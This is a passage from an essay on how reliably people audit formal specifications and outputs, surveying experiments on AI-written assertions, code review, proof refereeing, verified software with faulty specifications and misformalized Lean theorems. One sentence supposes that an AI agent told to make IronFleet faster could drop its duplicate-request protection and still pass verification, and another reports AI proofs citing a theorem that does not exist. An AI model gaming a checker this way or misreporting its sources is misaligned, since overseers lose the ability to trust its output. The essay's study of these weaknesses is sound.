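If readers approve too quickly, making them work through examples might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simpler game, in which the robot must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. Two other groups had to draw three winning plans that met the specification before calling it valid, or one losing plan that met it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each plan met the specification.

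| Group | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The analysis left out eight people who had given up, which made the groups so small that it could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Even if real, that gain would be a small benefit for twice the time. The 65 percent isn't clearly better than the 45 percent in the earlier experiment, because guessing would score 50 percent with the two answers offered here and 33 percent with the three offered earlier.

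A weakness in the exercise may explain the result. To approve a specification, a reader had to draw three winning plans, but no number of winning plans can show that a specification excludes losing ones. When the specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn plans that met it than participants who judged it correctly. Those who misjudged it understood the conditions well enough to satisfy them but missed what else the conditions allowed.

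One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. This is also a good way to read a specification for AI-written code.

A specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy in this experiment, so the approval bias found in 2023 did not clearly reappear. The bias did appear in the next large test, which was on programmers.

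### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an English description and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result fails a condition. The researchers told the programmers to assume that each function was correct and to judge whether the assertion described the function's behavior.

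Participants recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct and 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. The second figure is about what guessing would produce. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to approve one. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions made a detectable difference.

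The largest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. The incorrect assertion builds its own list to check the result against but doesn't remove repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it builds [1, 1] and so rejects the correct result, [1]. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion spotted that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one approved it. Both percentages are rough because each comes from only about a dozen answers.

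The correct assertion requires every item in the result to be in both lists, and the result to be in order without repeats. A function that always returns the empty list would pass, which is the same kind of gap as in the one-clause sorting specification. Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as correct if it never rejects a right result, even if it also accepts wrong ones, so the programmers who approved this one correctly answered the question they were asked.

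The 51 percent is therefore the rate at which programmers missed overspecification, meaning assertions that reject correct results. A failed proof would probably expose such a mistake. The experiment provides less evidence about underspecification, which a proof doesn't expose. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior. For correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and an automatic measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. The programmers had some sense of which assertions were stronger, but not nearly enough to find a missing clause reliably.

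If the same rates applied to specifications, an audit of this kind would achieve little. Suppose 20 specifications in 100 are faulty. Readers would approve 10 of the faulty ones and 59 of the 80 good ones, so about 15 percent of the approved specifications would still be faulty. They would also reject 21 good ones. A second reader would help little with faults that nearly everyone misses. If 90 percent of readers miss a fault, two readers working separately will both miss it about 81 percent of the time.

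Programmers were biased toward approving assertions on average, but on some items they were biased toward rejecting them. For a function that matches parentheses, they caught 82 percent of the incorrect assertions but recognized only 18 percent of the correct ones. In a follow-up study, 10 developers thought aloud. They tended to do well when they could compare an assertion with the description clause by clause. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 cases out of 12.

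English comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgments than exact comments did. They also made the programmers more confident than they were with no comment.

Other recent work on readers doesn't measure how many errors they catch. For *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a tool that generates specifications, 17 graduate students rated how clear specifications were and how well they captured the code's purpose. They gave the tool's specifications good ratings. But ratings can mislead. In Finney's earlier work, students thought a specification was less clear without separate blocks, yet scored equally well on both versions. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a stricter test, in which one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause to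 catch readers who answer from memory. As of November 2026, its benefit for readers "has not yet been measured".

### Would real auditors do better?

Many of these readers were students or members of the public, working for little or no pay. A professional auditor would have more time than the roughly two minutes Kaufman's programmers spent on each assertion, and more to lose from a mistake, but would also face much longer texts. Experience helped Vinter's readers of Z, helped a little in Siu's experiment, and made no detectable difference to Kaufman's programmers. None of these experiments tested people who had spent years with the system being specified. Hurley and colleagues suggest trying lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work involves finding cases that meet the rules but defeat their purpose.

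The readers in these experiments also had little or no help from software. In the flag example, a program could quickly search for a plan that meets the specification but still loses. Someone would first have to define losing exactly, though, and that definition could then be added to the specification. Hurley and colleagues chose a game with exact rules so they could mark the answers, and used those rules to stand in for intentions that are hard to write down. Software can still help with such intentions by showing people examples, as long as someone recognizes the bad ones.

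The biggest omission is that only Snook tested a second group on the program itself. People auditing the output might do no better than the low accuracies of 45 or 65 percent. In the flag game, whether the specification is easier to audit depends on what counts as the output. If it is a single plan, the auditor only has to follow one path across a grid, which is surely easier than judging the specification. If it is a controller that will produce thousands of plans, nobody can follow them all, so the auditor has to read either the controller's code or the specification.

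## How well people audit outputs directly

Programmers inspected code and mathematicians refereed proofs long before AI wrote either. Most records of these reviews include only the errors reviewers caught, because in an ordinary review nobody knows how many there were. Measuring the miss rate requires experiments with known errors.

### Reading code for known errors

In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Glenford Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. Some ran the program, and others read the code in small teams. They found between one and nine errors, with an average of 5.1, about a third of the total. Reading worked about as well as running the program. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

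That third is the share of errors found, not the share of faulty programs rejected. Someone who found only five of the 15 errors would still have rejected the program. If the program had contained a single error of about average difficulty for the experiment, about two in three auditors would have missed it and accepted the program.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) reports an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by either of two testing methods. They worked out what the smallest pieces of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. So even this direct audit relied on a specification, which the readers assumed was correct.

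The usual advice about how much code to review at once, and how fast, comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 to 400 lines, or once they read more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Fatigue and haste are likely reasons. But the defects weren't planted, so the number missed is unknown, and long changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects. Cohen's company also sold the review software. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 22 hours to read seL4's C code and 12 hours to read its specification, if people can read logic as fast as C.

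### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Lahiri argues that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often people review pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that hardly changed between early 2024 and June 2026. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the share was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 percent.

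The amount that reviewers write has changed more. By June 2026 they left 64 percent fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than in early 2024, and 54 percent fewer on other changes. We would expect such a drop from people with more to read and no more time, but it doesn't prove that reviewers miss more, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

Reviewers can also ask a model to read the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and were no faster or more confident. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

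Models can review short programs accurately without a person's help. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Sabry (2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs. The models wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of the correct programs, or 5.9 percent when they also had to explain and fix the code. Sabry expects 9.2 fixes that pass the tests for every 10 faulty programs. Since about 93 percent of the fixes passed, the models must have rejected nearly all the faulty programs.

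Deciding which programs were correct was harder. The released checking code never ran the assertions for one set of problems, and counterexamples showed that 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels were faulty. Reviewers who accept code because it passes its tests are relying on someone having checked those tests.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a kind of bug that careful reading may never expose. The experimenters planted one bug in each of five Python functions, and each was a bug only by the conventions of a particular field. One function charged a flat rate of tax where the rules have brackets. Another interpolated interest rates linearly where the convention is log-linear. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the function. The reviewers could spot the tax bug from the arithmetic. In all five reviews of the interest-rate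 function, they objected to a sorting assumption and then declared the code correct. Detection rates covered the same range when the experimenters tried models from different families.

The interest-rate code does what it appears to do. To see that it is wrong, a reviewer has to know what the owner wanted, and someone auditing a specification needs the same knowledge. A clause requiring linear interpolation would be as easy to approve as the code. Benchmarks may leave such cases out. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), for example, tests AI reviewers on 584 known defects, a set that excludes any judged undetectable by review.

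### Refereeing proofs

Refereeing in mathematics is less rigorous than its reputation suggests. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects the evidence. Editors of leading journals said in interviews that they get quick opinions about a paper's importance first, and that checking its correctness comes later, is slow and doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and probably most, are not really refereed. Published mathematics doesn't have notably fewer errors than other fields, and corrections are rare.

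Longer outputs are harder to audit. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were "99% certain" that the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. No referee ever read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004, and closing it took more than 1,200 pages.

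Refereeing can also work very well. Nick Katz, a referee for Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked questions that exposed the gap in it, but few papers get that much attention. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was false, and he blamed this on nobody checking a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. An unknown author's proof may not be checked at all. When Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long proof about magic squares, the reviewer declined to look for the error, because such proofs nearly always contain one and few experts would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested formalizing the proof in Lean instead, and doing so exposed a step that Fukui had never proved.

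Such stories can't supply a miss rate, because they leave out every error that nobody has found. A more systematic record comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten problems to four AI systems. One run failed, which left 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. Thirty experts graded them without knowing which system had written which, and each solution had two or three referees. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict:

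| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors or missing citations that are easy to put right | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

When referees were unsure whether a mathematical error called for minor or major revisions, the editors asked them if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix.

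The referees seem to have disagreed little about correctness. The published summaries describe splits only between neighboring grades, such as whether one solution needed major revisions or rejection. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the referees' reports to test AI checkers, leaving out the system with the most errors. Among the other three systems' solutions, the referees unanimously graded 13 as needing major revisions. The editors also failed 13 solutions from these systems, so apparently no referee would have passed any of those. The referees agreed less about which solutions were essentially flawless. The editors gave five solutions that grade, but all the referees did so for only three.

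The referees could all have missed the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. They also met in person and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. They compared the AI solutions with the human one in their reports, so they had a correct proof to guide them, which an auditor of a new theorem lacks.

The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest one. One solution relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to a real paper that contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this. Another solution cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it may fail on a set of measure zero. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error. Lean would reject both steps because it requires a proof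 of the exact result used.

If the referees spent the whole two-day meeting on this work, each report took between half and three quarters of a day. At that pace, two reports on each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would occupy thirty referees for five to seven weeks. Some of the papers are also far longer than 12 pages, and one has 199. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a sign error in one undermined two that depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others had needed repairs by the fourth day. More errors may surface as people read the papers.

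AI checkers can help people audit outputs. In a single run, Barkallah and colleagues' method found 66 percent of the errors that First Proof's referees had identified, and repeated runs raised this to 71 percent. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, eight runs of a smaller model missed about 40 percent of the known errors. Models released since probably do better.

In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. The best system solved nine problems out of ten, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for exposition, so even correct proofs could be unpleasant to check.

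### Outputs that are cheap to check

Some outputs can be checked directly, without a referee or a proof of correctness. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, however long it took to find the factors. A short program can check an exam timetable by confirming that no student has two exams at the same time and that each group fits in its room.

An explicit counterexample can settle a famous question with just as little checking. The Jacobian conjecture states that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention the three-dimensional counterexample, found with Claude, that Levent Alpöge presented in July 2026. To check a counterexample like this, a reader can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different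 points to the same place.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems in mathematics don't allow such a check, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Leech and colleagues count only 78 problems whose result is a counterexample among the 372 in OpenAI's October release. Not all counterexamples are easy to check, either. All four systems in First Proof's second round refuted a conjecture in topology by exhibiting one, and all four solutions passed. But the referees still had to follow an argument that the space in question couldn't be shrunk to a point, and one solution was difficult to verify because it barely indicated its method of calculation.

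A check of this kind also can't show that a better solution is impossible. A timetable with ten slots proves that ten are enough, but not that nine are too few. The checking program is itself a specification, so if it leaves out room sizes, it will accept a timetable that puts 200 students in a room for 30. The benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

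A long program is correct only if it works on every possible input, so running it on some of them leaves the rest unchecked. A *policy*, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each situation over time, is even harder to audit. If a heating controller reads three sensors with ten levels each, an auditor could check its response to all 1,000 combinations of readings. But whether the building eventually overheats depends on the order in which those combinations occur, and there are up to 10³⁰ possible sequences in ten steps. Watching the controller run reveals only the more common failures. After 300 runs without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than about 1 percent of runs, provided that future conditions resemble those in the test.

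### Which figures are comparable

Apart from Snook's comparison of Z with Java, which tested comprehension, the two most comparable studies are Myers's experiment and the one by Kaufman and colleagues. Both used short texts with known errors, and most participants in both were professionals. Myers's participants missed about two thirds of the errors in a program, while Kaufman's programmers missed 51 percent of the incorrect assertions. But Kaufman's programmers only had to judge whether each assertion was correct, so guessing would have caught half of the incorrect ones. Myers's participants had to locate each error, which is much harder to do by luck. The difference between the two figures therefore isn't evidence that specifications are easier to audit.

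The TiCoder study that Lahiri describes is a better match for Kaufman's task. In it, 15 professional developers without special help judged AI-written code correctly only 40 percent of the time. The sample is small, and the 40 percent covers all judgments, so it doesn't measure how often developers missed errors.

First Proof's results shouldn't be compared with those of the reader experiments. Its referees were specialists who may have spent half a day on 12 pages, while Kaufman's programmers spent about two minutes on each assertion, and nobody knows how many errors the referees missed. A fair comparison would give similar specialists the same amount of time to check formal statements of such problems, some of them subtly wrong. The GitHub figures can't be used for this comparison at all, because they measure how much people review, not how well.

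These uncertainties are large enough to change the answer. In the hypothetical comparison of two audits, the direct audit did slightly better, accepting 4 faulty programs in every 100 while the formal route accepted 5. If readers missed two thirds of faulty programs instead of 40 percent, as they might when each has a single error like Myers's, the direct audit would accept 6.7 in every 100 and the formal route would do better.

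## Verified software and protocols whose specifications were wrong

Unlike real projects, the experiments on readers used specifications whose faults were already known. In a real project, experts can review a wrong specification, and even complete a proof based on it, before anyone notices the error. The documented cases show how long the error took to find, what exposed it, and whether a person reading the program would have seen it sooner.

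### "The point of an error"

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program with a proof that it met its requirements. The program had to split a text into lines no longer than a set maximum, breaking only between words and fitting as many words as possible on each line.

The blog post *On formalism in specifications* (2016), which summarizes a later paper of the same name, reports that John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in the program, ranging from minor to serious. They were defending testing against the view that only proofs could establish that software was correct, and a faulty program with a published proof supported their case. But they blamed part of the problem on Naur's requirements, so they also rewrote those requirements in very careful English to correct them.

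Bertrand Meyer criticized that corrected version in 1985. It requires the program to report an error if a word is too long to fit on any line, and the output must be correct up to "the point of an error", which the specification does not define. If the maximum is 10 characters and the input is "an extraordinary day", the program could stop after "an", the last acceptable word, or after "extraordin", the last acceptable letter. A reader is likely to assume one of these interpretations without noticing the other.

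Meyer also found that the text never properly defines a line, which is what the program produces. Meyer (1985) calls such a gap "silence", meaning that no part of the text covers some feature of the problem. The text also requires a special character at the end of the input, which was only how certain computers of the time marked the end of a file. Meyer's charge that the text contradicts itself is weaker. The text describes the input once as a stream of characters and once as a sequence of words, but as a commenter on the blog post pointed out, it only says that the characters can be viewed as words.

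Running the program on "an extraordinary day" would have shown at once what it does with the long word, and an owner who disliked the result could have complained. For this fault, the output is easier to audit than the specification. Meyer's remedy was to write a formal specification, then base a new English description on it, because using formal notation leads the writer to ask questions that are easy to miss in prose. That helps the person who writes the specification, but someone who receives the finished formula hasn't gone through the same exercise.

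### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched three research prototypes, Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet, for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. IronFleet's specification is short compared with its code.

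| Where the bug was | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network, disk or clients | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let incorrect programs pass as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | Incorrect programs could pass |

Neither specification error had caused the existing servers to return a wrong result.

IronFleet's specification lacked a clause requiring servers to recognize duplicate requests. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so without this protection a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's servers did recognize duplicates. To demonstrate the gap in the specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the protection, and the altered program still passed verification.

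IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. They had known about it, and it did not conflict with their understanding of *linearizability*, the property they set out to prove. Roughly, a group of servers is linearizable if it behaves like a single server that handles requests one at a time. Fonseca and colleagues replied that, however linearizability is defined, applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. The developers added a comment to the source code to warn readers.

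The top-level description that omits this clause is at most 85 lines long, but Fonseca and colleagues admit that the omission wasn't obvious to them at first. A careful reader would have had a better chance of noticing it by reading the program, which contains code for discarding duplicates. The reader could have asked which clause required that code.

Chapar's error was in a small example program about photo sharing. A user who can see a post announcing a photo should also be able to see the photo. The program first checks that the post reads "Uploaded", then fetches the photo, and then reports a fault if the *post* is empty. The post can't be empty at that point, so the program can never report a fault. The last check should have been on the photo, a one-word change. A check like this is *vacuous*, meaning it passes for a trivial reason, here because the condition it tests for never arises.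 The check is part of the program, so reading the specification would have meant reading the program.

The errors in the tools were in the software around the prover, not in the part that reasons about proofs. For example, when the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. According to the newsletter Computer Things, bugs in provers are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. Still, in July 2026 Lean released a fix for an error in its kernel, the part that checks proofs (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could have made the kernel accept a false theorem, even under the strict procedure that Lean's manual recommends for AI-written proofs. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this error, but it had a different one that an attacker could have exploited at the same time.

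Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which servers agree with one another. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program, and people had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year in four widely used unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because a bug in a verified component survives only if it matches a gap in the specification or in a tool. The probability of such a match is the *q* in the comparison of two audits. IronFleet's programmers kept it low by writing the protection against duplicates, although this was not required.

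### A property missing from the Wi-Fi standard

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. This exchange is called the 4-way handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof that the handshake was correct.

Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reported a serious flaw in the handshake. The flaw contradicted neither the proof by He et al. that the key stays secret nor other researchers' finding that the encryption is secure on its own terms. The encryption gives each packet a number and is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key. The flaw let an outsider who did not know the key make a device reinstall it while it was already in use, which restarted the numbering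 and caused numbers to repeat.

The missing property, that a device never reinstalls a key while that key is in use, is easy to state. Neither proof needed it, because the first was about the handshake and the second assumed fresh numbers, and nobody had proved anything about the two together.

In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties*, researchers modelled the flawed handshake and tested the models against every security property the 802.11 standard requires. An auditor who compared this specification with the standard would have found nothing missing, yet the flawed models violated none of the properties. The same tool detected the flaw when the researchers added one more property.

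The summary of the proof wouldn't have raised suspicion either. Changhua He and colleagues wrote that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which sounds as if it covers lost and repeated messages. But according to Vanhoef, the proof showed that the negotiated key stays secret, which leaves open when, and how often, a device installs it.

In this case, reading the code did help. At a doctoral defense in July 2016, someone asked whether WPA2 was really secure. According to Vanhoef's slides from the following year, the answer was that it seemed so, since it had gone 14 years without attacks and had a security proof. In the slides, Vanhoef then asks what happens if an implementation calls its key-setting function a second time. A programmer who sees that function may well ask this, but someone who reads "the key is secret" has no particular reason to. Still, programmers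 had worked on such code for more than a decade without reporting a problem, so it would be wrong to say that an ordinary code review would have caught the flaw.

### A solvent exchange that lost its money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money without anyone's further approval. Balancer is an exchange built from such contracts. People deposit tokens in a shared pool, receive shares in it, and others trade against the pool. In 2022 the verification company Certora reviewed one version of Balancer's pools and proved two main properties, which it describes in Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025):

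1. The users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares.
2. Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Certora calls this solvency and says that users' balances therefore always reflected the assets in the pool. The two formulas don't guarantee this. If a pool had 100 shares and 100 coins, and traders got 90 of the coins out for almost nothing, both properties would still hold because nobody had created or destroyed a share, but each share would be worth only a tenth of a coin.

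On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer V2. When a customer asked for an exact amount of a token, the pool converted the amount at an exchange rate and dropped the fraction before working out the price. For 9 units at a rate of 1.1, it would calculate 9.9 and charge for 9, a discount of about 9 percent. For 9 million units, the same rounding would lose less than one unit. The attackers therefore shrank the pool's holdings until the discount was significant, then repeated the trade many times. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses, including those of projects that had copied the code, at more than $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

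In hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have caught the fault: exchanging one token for another and back never leaves anyone with more than they started with, and no operation lowers the value of a share. An owner who didn't know the code could have asked for either. It is less certain that the proof would then have failed, because Certora also says that replacing the pool's arithmetic with an abstraction, which made proofs simpler, can hide small rounding errors. If the abstraction doesn't round as the real code does, the missing property could hold for the model even though the contract violates it.

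Rekt's *Balancer* counts more than a dozen audit reports on the code by four firms since 2020, but some of them predate the faulty combination, which entered the code between July and September 2021. The firm where Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) work reviewed only versions from before the change. Another firm, Trail of Bits, reported similar rounding in a different kind of pool in 2021 but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it.

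A comment at the faulty line explains that amounts are always rounded in the same direction there, "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". The programmers had therefore identified the right line by working directly with the code, four years before the attack, but misjudged its consequences. The proof, which came about a year after the faulty code, did not address those consequences. After the attack, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) advised projects to document and test their invariants (conditions that must always hold) thoroughly, because the simple rule of rounding in the exchange's favor no longer catches every case.

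### A wrong formula next to correct code

The fault can also be entirely on the side of the specification. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers. The company Cryspen publishes an implementation in its library libcrux, along with a formal specification. One step in ML-KEM takes a number *y* that has been squeezed into *d* bits and scales it back up, to the nearest whole number to 3329*y*/2^*d*. To round to the nearest whole number, a programmer adds half the divisor and then rounds down:

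⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

The specification had this instead:

⌊(3329*y* + 1664) / 2^*d*⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the opposite operation, defined just above, which divides by 3329, and somebody evidently copied it from there. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the wrong formula gives 832 where the standard gives 0.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reports this error and a second one. The formula for encryption was missing a conversion, so the specification added numbers in two incompatible representations. Both errors had been there for about 18 months, since the first version in August 2024. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote them, so inexperience doesn't explain them.

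Symbolic Software slightly overstates the first error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for each of the five values of *d* listed in its post. The claim is right for four of the values, but when *d* is 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For example, both give 0 when *y* is 0.

In both places the program followed the standard, so an auditor who read only the program would have been right to approve it. An attempt to prove that the program met the specification would have failed immediately, because the two compute different things. But the project's build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it, while a status file listed the module as verified. The errors survived because nobody had run the proof check, which machines do reliably.

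Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, and its tone reflects that, but the formulas can be checked by hand and are wrong. On the same day, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. These two errors don't contradict that, because they are in the specification. In *Verification Theatre*, a later paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counted thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, a split somewhat like the one Fonseca and colleagues had found.

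### The recurring mechanisms

Each case went wrong in a way that recurs in other software. The times below are approximate and run from publication of the specification or proof to the public report of the error.

| Mechanism | Case | Time to discovery | Was the program wrong too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undefined phrase | Text formatting | 10 years | Depends on the reading |
| A missing clause | IronFleet | 2 years | No |
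| A condition that never arises | Chapar | 1 year | No |
| A property nobody thought to state | WPA2 | 12 years | Yes |
| A definition weaker than its name | Balancer | 3 years | Yes |
| A wrong formula | libcrux | 18 months | No |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Balancer also lacked a property that nobody had stated, and IronFleet's "linearizability" was weaker than some readers expected.

A patient reader can find the vacuous check and the wrong formula in the specification itself by working through a single case, such as *y* = 0. To find a missing clause or property, a reader needs another source of ideas about what could go wrong. The code was such a source in the IronFleet and WPA2 cases, and an owner who stops reading code altogether loses it.

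Users were exposed to harm only where the program was also wrong. The "No" entries in the table are less reassuring for software that AI agents write to satisfy a checker. An agent told to make IronFleet faster might remove the protection against duplicates, and the code would still pass verification.

### Cases that nobody reports

Six cases can't show how often specifications are wrong, because people have little reason to report a specification that has stayed correct. These six became known because someone lost money, wanted a publication or had a grievance.

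Bhargavan, who also worked on HACL*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, provides the closest thing to a record of the successes. In nine years, the library's developers twice found errors in its specifications, while bugs were more common in the unverified code around the verified part. Two is a small number for a library that covers most modern cryptographic algorithms, but it is a developer's own count and includes only errors that somebody found. A similar count for WPA2 would not have included its missing property until 2017.

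Errors caught early usually go unreported. Category Labs, which works on a blockchain, is an exception. Its engineers began formally verifying a design document before any code existed, and the bugs they report finding include a faulty balance check. If catching errors this early is common, published failures make formal specification look worse than it is, because they leave out the drafts that were corrected in time.

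In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a blogger removed the proofs and had Claude attack the program. More than 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification, and a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

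One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger takes this to mean that the pair of functions is "entirely correct". Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for two functions that copy their input unchanged. The agents proved other properties, and no one has suggested that their program cheats. But this theorem has the same kind of gap as the one-clause sorting specification, and the post doesn't mention it, even though its subject is the limits of verification.

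To measure how often specifications are wrong, someone has to check a whole collection of them, including those that nobody has complained about. Hardly any such surveys exist for software, but mathematicians have begun to make them for formal statements of theorems.

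## How often formal statements of mathematical problems are wrong

The largest documented record of audited specifications is Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean that Google DeepMind first released in May 2025. The paper about it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved research problems, and the rest are supporting statements, mostly small tests of the definitions. About 45 percent of the statements come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions when he died in 1996.

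A human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution. Core maintainers of Mathlib and other outside experts also audited the initial problems before the first release. Few readers in the experiments were as well prepared as these experts. Contributors have still had to fix 291 *misformalizations*, formal statements that don't accurately express the informal ones they are based on.

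### What went wrong in 291 cases

*Formal Conjectures* sorts the errors into six kinds:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The formalizer drops a condition that is in the source, or uses the wrong quantifier or connective | 140 | 48% |
| Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean represents numbers or operations | 103 | 35% |
| Implicit convention | The source relies on something experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
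| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 | 5% |
| Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently than the formalizer expected | 9 | 3% |
| Mathematical | The source contains a real mistake | 1 | 0.3% |

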